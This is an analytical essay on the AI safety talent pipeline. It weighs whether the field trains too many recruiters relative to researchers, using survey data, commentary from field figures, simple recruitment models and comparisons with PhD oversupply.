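*AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, an April 2026 post by Topaz, agucova and Bates, gives the fullest version of this diagnosis. A generalist, in their sense, works on people and projects instead of research, for example as a programme manager, field-builder, chief of staff or founder. They report that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a generalist vacancy may draw hundreds of applications, but often no more than five from people who are competent, committed to the mission and familiar enough with AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours, IAPS heard from only a few qualified people when it tried to hire someone to help run its heavily oversubscribed policy fellowship.

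Topaz and colleagues attribute the shortage of field-builders to a lack of training and career routes. About 20 fellowships train researchers, and only about seven programmes train anyone else. Someone who wants to organise usually runs a university group, then hopes a field-building organisation will hire her, with no recognised step in between. Topaz and colleagues estimate that the dedicated routes produce only five to ten field-building hires a year.

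That is few compared with the number of posts. If the 123 field-builders counted earlier grow by 25% a year and a tenth of them leave, employers must fill about 43 posts a year, and the dedicated routes supply enough people for between an eighth and a quarter of them. On the same assumptions, research has nearly six fellows for every vacancy. The estimate of 300 non-research fellows in 2026 overstates the number of future organisers, because it includes two programmes that prepare people for policy jobs, which this report counts as direct work, and Pathfinder, most of whose participants go into research.

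But people don't need a field-building fellowship to become field-builders. Employers could hire some of the many research fellows who won't find a research post, so the claim that field-builders are scarcer depends on why those fellows don't apply or why employers don't want them.

Kidd thinks status is a large part of the answer. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he writes that researchers get more prestige, higher pay and better access to offices and advisers, so talented people do best by becoming researchers. He also says that the people most worried about AI tend to be sceptical and risk-averse, which makes them poorly suited to starting organisations. Kidd declares his conflict of interest and describes his post as "hot takes" with less support than he would like. Buck Shlegeris agreed that people undervalue such work and said this makes MATS less prestigious and harder to hire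 for. Neel Nanda disagreed, at least about founders, who he thinks have fairly high status once their organisation has some momentum.

Pay seems to count against the claim that field-builders are scarcer than researchers. Employers who are short of workers usually raise wages, yet 80,000 Hours says that the median technical role pays more than the median field-building role. This may be because AI companies bid for the same engineers and push up technical salaries. But a funder who thinks field-building is badly underrated could test the idea by paying more for it. One commenter under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* proposed a form of insurance. If Coefficient had encouraged someone to start a field-building project, and they failed and couldn't find another decent job, it would guarantee them a stipend for up to five years. The commenter expected most claims to last only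 a few months. A sharp rise in applications would show that fear of an insecure career had been keeping people away.

A graduate of Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for pre-university students, argued in a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that selecting people for research ability can miss those better suited to other work. Research fellowships accept fewer than 5% of applicants, so the people they admit are exceptional at research. Some of them later run organisations or do advocacy, which may be only their second-best skill. Someone who just misses a research fellowship, at the 94th percentile of research ability, might be at the 99th percentile for advocacy and never find out. The percentiles are illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible. The graduate also found only three full-time fellowships for non-researchers, none of which accepted more than 2% of applicants. That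 suggests plenty of people want the work but the field lacks places to train them.

The sources for the diagnosis also overlap a good deal. Topaz and colleagues made it while announcing a new training programme for generalists, run by Kairos and Constellation, and they refer readers to Bergal and 80,000 Hours for more. 80,000 Hours is itself a field-building organisation that Bergal's team funds, and it quotes her approvingly and thanks her and Topaz for comments. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on the subject, thanks Topaz, Kidd and two of Bergal's current or former colleagues. Its author, who had been in the field for four months on a field-building fellowship, warns that most of the evidence comes from MATS and Coefficient's grantmakers. These people know the hiring market very well and may well be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than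 the same number of separate studies would be.

### What the Coefficient surveys measured

Bergal thinks many marginal hires at research organisations would do more good in field-building, which is a stronger claim than that field-building posts are hard to fill. Most of her evidence is about whether field-building changes people's careers, and the best of it comes from the surveys her team ran in 2020 and 2023.

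Each survey went to a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. One question asked them to list, without prompting, the four influences that had mattered most to their career, and answers such as "my partner" were allowed. About 197 people (60%) named a programme or organisation funded by Coefficient in 2023.

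| Influence | Respondents naming it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood's bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| The online AI safety course | 5 | 2% |

The survey is much better evidence about student groups and careers advice than about the courses and fellowships that now make up most of the pipeline. This is partly because its answers mostly cover 2020 to 2022, and MATS first accepted open applications in summer 2022.

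Bergal's team tries to correct for some of the biases she acknowledges, such as the bias from finding respondents partly through field-building organisations, but she doesn't say how large the corrections are. The table also depends on the team's judgement, since they sorted the written answers into categories by hand.

Even a perfect version of this survey wouldn't answer the pyramid objection, because it counts recruits who became recruiters the same as those who became researchers. If the field were made up entirely of recruiters, everyone could still name the recruiter who brought them in, and the figure would be 100%.

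It also omits people who took part and then left. The 82 respondents who credited a university group might have come from groups with a thousand members in total or fifty thousand, and a funder would judge those cases very differently.

Coefficient could probably settle the first of these points without a new survey, just by sorting the 197 respondents by job, because it chose them partly by where they worked. The survey would count strongly against the pyramid objection if a tenth of them were field-builders, and in favour of it if half were.

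### Should the next research hire run a programme instead?

Bergal also asked several people who don't work on field-building what they thought. Julian Hazell and Trevor Levin, who then worked on AI governance at Coefficient, both supported her, and Hazell said he would move a decent number of researchers and policy staff into field-building if he could. They are her colleagues, though, and Hazell has funded field-building himself. Shlegeris didn't know how many of the marginal hires could found or steer a good organisation, but thought those who could should strongly consider it.

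One reason Bergal could be right is that researchers may be easier to replace than field-builders. Suppose a researcher leaves for a field-building post, and her old employer replaces her with someone 80% as good. Suppose also that her field-building leads to as much extra research as she used to do herself, and that the next-best candidate for the post would have achieved half of that. If she moves, the field loses a fifth of her old output but gains the equivalent of half of it, so she should move, even though she is no more productive in the new post. This would happen if research jobs had many good applicants and field-building jobs had few.

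But if her replacement as a researcher is only 40% as good, the field loses three-fifths and gains a half, so she should stay in research. 80,000 Hours says there is often a significant gap between the best and second-best candidates for a job in AI safety, which would include research jobs. The shortage of supervisors is another reason for caution. A hire who could have led a field-building organisation could quite likely supervise juniors soon, so moving her would ease one shortage by worsening another.

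Some field-building doesn't need people like her. Bergal writes that programmes and events can have a sizeable impact without meeting an exceptionally high standard, which makes them a good choice for a wide range of people. If so, they don't need a Redwood researcher to run them. The Redwood researcher's claim fits better with posts such as chief executive of Constellation, which she advertises in the same article and which few people could do well.

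Founders are the clearest case in which replacement matters. One commenter under Kidd's post points out that without its founder, an organisation and all its jobs may never exist. But it is unclear whether founders are in short supply. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence that they are, and no incubator that had reported a lack of promising ones. Kidd says that about 10% of MATS alumni have founded something, although he did little to encourage them beyond a short talk in each programme and an offer to chat. He takes this as a sign that founders come forward once told it's an option, but it could equally mean that the field already has a decent supply.

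Kidd also groups founders with field-builders, although they can have opposite effects on competition for research jobs. Starting a research organisation creates jobs, while starting an introductory course mostly creates applicants. The field could easily have too few people starting research organisations but enough starting courses.

### Should recruiters have done research?

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood, agreed with Bergal that people undervalue field-building, but he wants people doing direct work to spend a larger share of their time on it. He thinks the two kinds of work help each other. If each of the 1,000 people in direct work spent two more hours of a 40-hour week on field-building, that would add 50 FTEs, about two-fifths of the present number of field-builders, and reduce the field's direct work by 5%. Researchers can give talks, advise students and judge applications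 in two hours a week, but that isn't enough time to run a fellowship's admissions, housing and payroll. Greenblatt's proposal would therefore reduce the need for professional organisers without removing it.

The field-builder who described BlueDot graduates stuck after their course would also have people who want to build the field first spend about six months on an odd research project, and people who want to run an incubator first run an organisation for a year. Otherwise, the writer argues, they can't tell good research agendas from bad ones, so they send trainees to established researchers. Many of those work at AI companies, and the writer thinks the field ends up with less variety than it needs. The writer's favourite counterexample is Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, which picked researchers from other disciplines. Its founders could judge their work because they did research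 themselves. The writer discloses working on similar research.

Oliver Habryka makes a version of the same charge when he complains that MATS staff don't do research. He thinks this makes it harder for them to steer the programme, and his reasoning would apply to any charity in the field. A company with a bad product eventually loses its customers, but a training programme has no market to correct it, so its leaders need to understand the problem themselves and have their own ways of finding out when they are wrong. Habryka is hardly neutral, since his organisation, Lightcone, also does a kind of field-building, but he has no obvious interest in whether MATS employs researchers.

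Kidd replied that MATS doesn't rely on its staff to judge research. A committee of experts chooses the mentors, and MATS deliberately includes members who disagree with each other and picks some mentors for variety. Kidd concedes that choosing the committee introduces some bias. Another critic complained that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real technical problems. Kidd answered that the complaint was about two people, and that the decision had been tough and informed by past fellows' feedback. The critic, who also called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation they had encountered, thought deferring to a committee made it too easy to avoid responsibility.

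Another of Kidd's answers gives some support to Habryka's point about steering. Habryka had guessed that mentors were giving higher ratings because more of them now wanted fellows who were good at machine learning and cared less whether those fellows understood the strategic questions. Kidd said this was basically right and that he considered it an advantage. He may be correct, but MATS is choosing what kind of researcher the field should have when it decides whom to ask for advice and which mentors to accept. Whoever makes that choice should understand research, even if the logistics staff don't.

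The record of successful organisations is inconclusive. Nanda struggles to think of an AI safety organisation that went well without a highly experienced co-founder, though he considers field-building a bit less risky to start than research. Kidd replied that Nanda himself had written relatively few papers and had little mentoring experience when first asked to mentor for MATS, and turned out to be excellent. But Nanda was already a researcher, so his success doesn't show that someone with no research experience would do as well. Kidd's better examples are the founders and leaders of BlueDot, Kairos and MATS, who had all learned to organise in the effective altruism movement before they built up their organisations. These examples suggest that organising experience matters at least as much as research experience for running a large programme, though Kidd chose them himself and is one of them.

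Research management probably needs both research and management skills. The Non-Trivial graduate asked readers to compare two candidates for a senior management job. One was a former MATS fellow who had risen through research, and the other was a tech-company manager with a business degree who had discovered AI safety in mid-career. The graduate suspected that employers would unfairly prefer the former fellow. A commenter who had done a lot of hiring said they would choose the fellow, because they could teach a researcher to be an adequate manager but couldn't teach the manager enough technical understanding to set good priorities. The graduate replied that this had changed their mind.

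### Too many beginners and too few managers

Field-building seems to have the same imbalance as research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a market that mostly offers employers juniors who care about the mission or senior people who don't. In separate interviews, senior staff at AI safety organisations said they saw no shortage of motivated beginners but lacked people with years of experience in operations, management or dealing with institutions. But one of them, at a small research organisation, said this shortage wasn't among its main challenges, and that it had solved its latest operations difficulty by hiring through a referral.

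Both diagnoses can therefore be true. Suppose 20 student organisers a year want a career in field-building, and there are 43 posts to fill, of which 13 suit beginners and 30 need experience. Seven organisers find nothing, and employers can't find the 30 managers they need. A critic who talks to the students will say that the field trains organisers it can't use, while an employer will say that field-builders are desperately scarce. Recruiting another 20 students would leave 27 with nothing and wouldn't fill any senior posts for years. These numbers are invented, but the split matches what both sides report.

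Employers may be causing part of the shortage by looking mainly inside the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* claims that there are almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community. A commenter found this astounding and pointed to the environmental, labour and civil rights movements, and to the Sierra Club, which has about four million members and has organised since the nineteenth century. The author replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because they don't gather in one place or call themselves field-builders. Recruiters ought to be able to overcome both difficulties.

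It is less clear whether outsiders could do the work. Several of the interviewed staff thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist roles in weeks, but that professional judgement takes years to acquire. A commenter who used to run a regional AI safety group doubted that newcomers could learn so quickly without far more mentoring than anyone now provides. If the interviewees are right, employers have been rejecting people they could have used, and the shortage of managers is fairly easy to fix. But if newcomers need that much mentoring, training a manager takes up the time of someone already in the field, just as training a researcher does.

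The Generator Residency, the programme that Topaz and colleagues were announcing, should provide some evidence on whether employers want beginners. The plan was to take 15 to 30 people from June to August 2026, have them run projects such as conferences and recruitment drives, and place most of those who wanted jobs within a year. If employers hire them quickly, the shortage extends to junior organisers. If most are still looking for work in the summer of 2027, employers were probably short of experienced organisers, and another intake of beginners would strengthen the critics' case.

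## Does a young field naturally start with many recruiters?

Defenders can accept these headcounts but argue that they were taken too early. A field that has only just built its programmes will have many staff and few graduates, because programmes need staff before anyone can graduate. A new medical school, for example, employs lecturers for years before it produces a doctor, and that doesn't mean medicine mainly produces more lecturers.

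In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the philosopher Toby Ord recommended more work on growth, training and choosing a direction "over the next decade", and more research after that. Distant risks are hard to see clearly, he argued, so someone who spends ten years making AI safer may pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or solve a problem that ordinary AI research would have solved anyway. Recruits, money and influence are safer because a movement can direct them at whatever turns out to matter. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred later hours of work. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, earns academic respect or keeps a movement going.

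The decade this argument covered ended in 2024. In 2014 Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate gave AI an even chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040. In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, he put his own median for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if misaligned, at 2038. The two thresholds aren't quite the same, but the estimated date was 26 years away in 2014 and about 12 years away in 2026. Anyone who uses the 2014 essay to defend a recruiter-heavy field should expect the recruiters' share to be falling by now.

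A post on the Effective Altruism Forum describes the field's history in similar stages. Before about 2016, a few thinkers worked out why AI safety mattered. From 2016 to 2021, the early workers built skills, connections and programmes, although much of their research may have had little direct effect. When AI became a public subject in 2022, they were ready to train the newcomers. The writer hopes to use the same approach on other problems that AI raises. One reader objected that a community of well under a thousand people was not a success worth copying. The history is plausible, but we can't tell from a single field whether a different order would have worked better.

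### How long the early phase lasts

We can use the recruitment model to put a length on the early phase. If a field starts with field-builders only, the ratio of researchers to field-builders after *t* years is

*R*/*O* = ((1 − *f*)/*f*)(1 − e^(−*rft*))

The number of researchers per field-builder depends on the long-run ratio and on how close the field has come to it. Suppose a field starts with only field-builders, each field-builder recruits two people a year, and a fifth of recruits become field-builders. The long-run ratio is four researchers per field-builder, but the field has only 1.3 after one year and 3.5 after five. A critic who counted people at the end of the first year would see a field that looks much more like a pyramid scheme than it eventually will.

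The gap to the long-run ratio halves every 0.69/(*rf*) years, which is 1.7 years in this example. If each field-builder recruited one person every two years, the gap would take about seven years to halve. A field's youth can therefore explain an imbalance for longer if the field recruits slowly, and few people would describe AI safety that way. If the number of field-builders grows by 25% a year while a tenth of them leave, *rf* is 0.35 and the gap halves every two years. MATS and Constellation date from 2021, so at that rate about three-quarters of any imbalance they began with should have gone by the end of 2025.

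The defenders have a better argument based on training time. Suppose recruiters start work at once, researchers need *L* years of training, and the field grows at a rate *g*. Today's new researchers come from the smaller group of recruiters who were working *L* years ago, so the ratio of researchers to recruiters settles at ((1 − *f*)/*f*)e^(−*gL*). If a tenth of people leave each year, the example field grows by 30% a year. A year of training lowers its ratio from four to three, and five years, about the length of a doctorate, lowers it to 0.9. The ratio recovers when growth stops, so a fast-growing field with long training can look like a pyramid even if it isn't one.

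For AI safety the effect is modest because training is short. With 25% growth and a year of training, the ratio of researchers to field-builders would be about 22% below its eventual level, so eight researchers per field-builder today would become about ten.

### AI safety began with researchers

The bigger difficulty is that AI safety doesn't seem to have started with field-builders. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the field's oldest research institutes date from 2000 and 2005, and a reader recalled at most 30 people doing the research in 2015. Suppose a field starts with 30 researchers and one organiser, and then recruits as in the example.

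| Years | Starting with field-builders only | Starting with 30 researchers per field-builder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 21.4 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 15.7 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

Both fields end up with four researchers per field-builder, but in the second the ratio starts higher and falls to four. The second field never looks top-heavy, though each year it looks slightly more like what critics fear. The headcounts gave a ratio of roughly eight for the end of 2025, which could be a stage in such a decline.

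Defenders can answer that AI safety borrowed its first recruiters from effective altruism. Bergal notes that many more people reached the field through effective altruism before 2023, and no list of AI safety staff includes the organisers of those groups and conferences. If we counted them, the early field would look more like the middle column. This is fair, but it also means that the field began with more recruiters than its headcounts show and has since added professional ones of its own.

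### When recruiting should stop

The early-growth defence implies that recruiters should eventually stop recruiting. To work out when, suppose safety research is useful only until some deadline, such as the arrival of AI that nobody can correct. Each person can either do direct work or recruit *r* people a year who wouldn't otherwise have joined. Recruits train for *L* years and are then as good as the person who recruited them.

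With *T* years left, a recruit who starts now will do *T* − *L* years of work. A year spent recruiting at that point is therefore worth about *r*(*T* − *L*) years of research, and a year of direct work is worth one. Recruiting pays while *r*(*T* − *L*) is greater than one, which means until

*T* = *L* + 1/*r*

years remain. It makes no difference to the stopping point that recruits could recruit too. Someone recruited at that moment will finish training with only 1/*r* years left, so she should go straight into research.

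With one recruit every two years (*r* = 0.5) and a year of training, recruiting should stop three years before the deadline. Someone with ten years left should recruit for seven and do research for three. Even if none of their recruits recruit anyone, this produces about 22 years of research, compared with ten if they did research the whole time. With only two years left, spending both on recruiting would produce three months of research instead of two years.

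The figure of 0.5 is invented, but the earlier estimates give a similar one. Direct work has nearly three vacancies a year for each field-builder. If field-builders were responsible for a sixth of the people who fill them, which is about the share that BlueDot claims for its 2022 course, *r* would be 0.46. This estimate depends heavily on BlueDot's assessment of its own course.

If only half of recruits find a post, the point at which to stop recruiting moves from three years before the deadline to five, and if only a quarter do, it moves to nine. But a recruiter who switches to research needs a post too. If posts are scarce, she takes one that another good candidate would have filled, so her own research also adds less. If scarcity reduces the value of her work and her recruits' work by the same proportion, the stopping point goes back to three years. A shortage of posts is therefore a strong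 reason for a researcher to keep a hard-to-fill job, but a much weaker reason for an organiser to look for a research post.

Research may also be worth more now than later. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* argues for working earlier, because extra work has diminishing returns and more people will probably work on these risks in future. If a year of research loses a fifth of its value for each year it is delayed, recruiting should stop 4.7 years before the deadline. If it loses more than about 30%, recruiting is never the better choice. Ord's point about distant risks favours waiting, since people waste less effort once they know what the problem looks like. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* points out that direct work aimed at an early deadline also builds a research community, which can work on other problems if the deadline comes later.

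The sensible version of the rule has the share of the field's effort spent on recruiting shrink as the deadline gets closer. If the whole field recruited until a certain day and then switched to research, the recruits would find no projects and nobody who had ever done one. *How valuable is movement growth?* similarly argues that growth may matter a great deal for a young movement but can't always beat direct work.

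### If nobody knows the deadline

If the deadline is uncertain, we replace *T* − *L* by the expected number of years a recruit will work after training. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the deadline is two years away and a 30% chance that it is ten. With one year of training, a recruit can expect to work for 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.4 years. At one recruit every two years, recruiting now is worth 1.7 times as much as direct work, although there is a 70% chance that direct work would have turned out better.

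Ord reports a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading figure among those who expect powerful AI soon. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is four years away, with a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. Even if we count no work from the half of his forecast in which AI arrives within four years, and use the shortest wait consistent with the rest, a recruit with a year of training can expect at least 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 24 = 3.6 years of work. Two years would be enough to justify recruiting at *r* = 0.5. Two-thirds of the 3.6 years comes from the 10% chance of a very late arrival, but the figure is still 2.1 if we ignore everything after the first ten years. So expecting AI soon doesn't make recruiting a bad idea unless you are also fairly sure of it.

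Ord applies similar reasoning to his own work. He puts the chance of transformative AI in the next five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its value. He lists training promising students and building a community among the activities that mostly do worse than shorter-term options over three years but can do better over longer periods. He and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined in the 17 years since. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

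He also gives two reasons for leaning the other way. AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be, and people should put somewhat more weight on early arrival than its probability alone justifies, because the world would be least prepared then. In the 70/30 example, the extra weight would make direct work the better choice if it made a year of research worth more than three times as much in the two-year case as in the ten-year case.

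Uncertainty about the deadline creates a problem for the early-growth defence. Suppose the chance that the deadline arrives in the next year stays constant, so that people learn nothing about its timing as the years pass. With a year of training and *r* = 0.5, recruiting is worthwhile whenever that chance is below about 30%. It is then as worthwhile in the fifth year as in the first, so the field never reaches a point where it should stop. A field could reason well until the deadline and still look, in hindsight, as if it had recruited when it should have worked on safety.

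### What people disagreed about in 2026

In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a reader asked whether short timelines should favour direct work. Bergal replied that they count somewhat against programmes for school pupils, but that most field-building still looks very good even if AI arrives very soon, because she had often seen people, including some university students, begin useful work within a year of getting involved. Another commenter said that some school pupils also do so within a year.

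The stopping rule suggests that fast training alone doesn't make recruiting worthwhile. With two years left, a recruiter who brings in one person every two years would break even only if training took no time. To break even, she needs two recruits every three years if training takes six months, and one every year if it takes a year. Bergal's conclusion about very short timelines therefore depends on how many people each field-builder brings in who wouldn't have come anyway. She may be right about that for the best programmes, but she has funded field-building for years and is more likely to remember the students who moved quickly than those who drifted away.

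The commenter who expects AI to outdo top human experts by about 2028, and half of new entrants to fall permanently behind AI systems at research, would already give less priority to the earliest parts of the pipeline. That conclusion follows easily from the premises, because if half of recruits are no use, *r* falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and recruiting should stop five years before the deadline. Someone else replied that newcomers can contribute without five years of research experience because AI models fill the gaps in their knowledge. The commenter answered that people who understand too little about AI safety would soon only be managing AI agents, which another agent could do, and that mentors would gain little from working with them. The commenter agreed that this applies much less to policy and communications, which suggests changing what the programmes teach at least as much as shrinking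 them.

In March 2026, another commenter expected far more money for AI safety very soon, from Anthropic staff who plan to donate and from growing public concern, but gave no date or amount. The field would then lack people to spend it on, and programmes take time to set up. If the prediction is right, the field should train people before the new posts exist. But if the posts appear in two years, someone who finishes training in one will spend a year looking for work, and the stopping point moves from three years before the deadline to four. The field also couldn't add supervisors quickly, even with more money.

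The strongest objection in the same discussion was that field-building can bring the deadline forward. One commenter argued that, on a loose reading, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came out of early efforts to interest people in catastrophic risk, and that if they count, field-building has probably done much more harm than good so far. Even a small acceleration would matter. If a thousand researchers each lose one day, the field loses 2.7 years of research, which is more than a year of recruiting produces at *r* = 0.5 with five years left. Bergal thinks that a world without the early movement would have faced the same risks more blindly and without much extra time to prepare. She adds that so many other people now invest in AI that new recruits can hardly speed it up. Her second point is persuasive for a student joining a reading group today, but less so for the field's first years, when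 recruiting should be heaviest according to the early-growth defence.

### Professors and their students

Universities show what happens to a field that keeps training people after its growth slows. In *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, Ghaffarzadegan, Xue and Larson (2013) introduced the reproductive number of professors described earlier, *R*₀, which is unrelated to the *R* for researchers above. They estimated it at 7.8 for American engineering, so 12.8% of graduates could have an academic career if the number of posts stayed constant.

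In the update by Roy and colleagues, the chance of a post fell from 18.5% in 2006 to 10.9% in 2014 and then stayed between 11% and 12% until 2021. The number of PhDs per professor ranged from 2.5 in architectural engineering to 17.3 in environmental engineering, though universities classify the latter inconsistently. In *A Note on PhD Population Growth in Biomedical Sciences* (2014), Ghaffarzadegan, Hawley and colleagues estimate that biomedicine has one tenure-track post for every 6.3 PhDs, and say that the rest must leave academia or stay in lower-paid temporary jobs. None of these fields was young, so a surplus of trainees can evidently become permanent.

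The calculation also shows that early growth can hide an oversupply of trainees. An engineering professor produces about 0.4 PhDs a year, and with twenty-year careers a twentieth of posts fall vacant each year, which gives the one-in-eight chance. If the number of posts grew by 25% a year, there would be 0.3 vacancies per professor, enough for about three-quarters of graduates. Professors would be training as many people as before, but the oversupply would not become obvious until growth stopped. AI safety may now be in that position. The earlier estimate of nearly six research fellows per vacancy assumed 25% growth. With no growth, a field of 1,000 people that loses a tenth of them each year has 100 vacancies, or one for every 20 fellows.

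The comparison is unfair to both fields in some respects. A critic in Discover objected that many PhDs never wanted to be professors, so a healthy *R*₀ must be higher than one, perhaps much higher. *Sure you are ready?*, a study of how German universities recruit professors, reports about 30,000 new PhDs a year and 49,293 professors, of whom roughly 2.6% retire each year. That leaves about 1,300 vacancies a year, enough for about 4% of graduates. About a third of graduates aim for a professorship, and even if only they competed for the vacancies, their chance would be about 13%.

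Professors also do research, so in this report's terms they are mentors. A field with a high *R*₀ has too few posts for its trainees, but this is not evidence that they mostly become recruiters. Doctoral students spend years producing research that would be worth having even if they all left afterwards, whereas a BlueDot student produces very little. One clear advantage of the AI safety field is that it can change course quickly. A university that admits too many doctoral students must support them for years, while a funder who thinks there are too many fellows can cut next year's places. Coefficient pays for enough of the pipeline that its decision alone would make a large difference.

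### How to tell a phase from a pattern

If a field is growing out of an early phase, its ratio of researchers to field-builders should rise. The most direct evidence would be that ratio at several dates, counted the same way each time. The earlier estimates show it falling from eight at the end of 2025 to a little over seven in 2026, but part of that fall may come from the suspected undercount of MATS staff. If MATS had 45 people all along, the ratio was 6.8 in 2025 and has risen. Asking MATS how many staff it had in December 2025 would show whether the ratio rose or fell.

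A shift towards field-building appears in new jobs before it appears in the total. On the same figures, the field added 250 people in direct work and 47 field-builders, a ratio of about five to one. If MATS's recorded growth was only an error, the field added 22 field-builders and the ratio is about eleven to one. When field-building makes up a larger share of new jobs than of existing ones, the field is moving towards the situation critics describe, even if the overall ratio still looks healthy. If BlueDot and Kairos reach their hiring targets and other field-building organisations stay the same size, direct work has to grow from about 1,250 people to about 1,500 to keep the ratio the same.

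A slowdown in the field's growth would show whether the programmes respond to demand. If the number of fellows falls along with the number of vacancies, they were doing so. If the programmes keep expanding while vacancies fall, AI safety will be following the same path as engineering, and its graduates will be the first to notice the shortage of posts.

Another useful piece of evidence would be whether field-builders move to direct work as their own forecast dates approach. Someone who is confident that the deadline is 2028 and brings in one extra person every two years should already have moved, while someone with broad uncertainty can reasonably keep recruiting. Funders could make the difference visible by writing down now what would lead them to shift money from training to research, such as a certain number of fellows per vacancy or a certain forecast.
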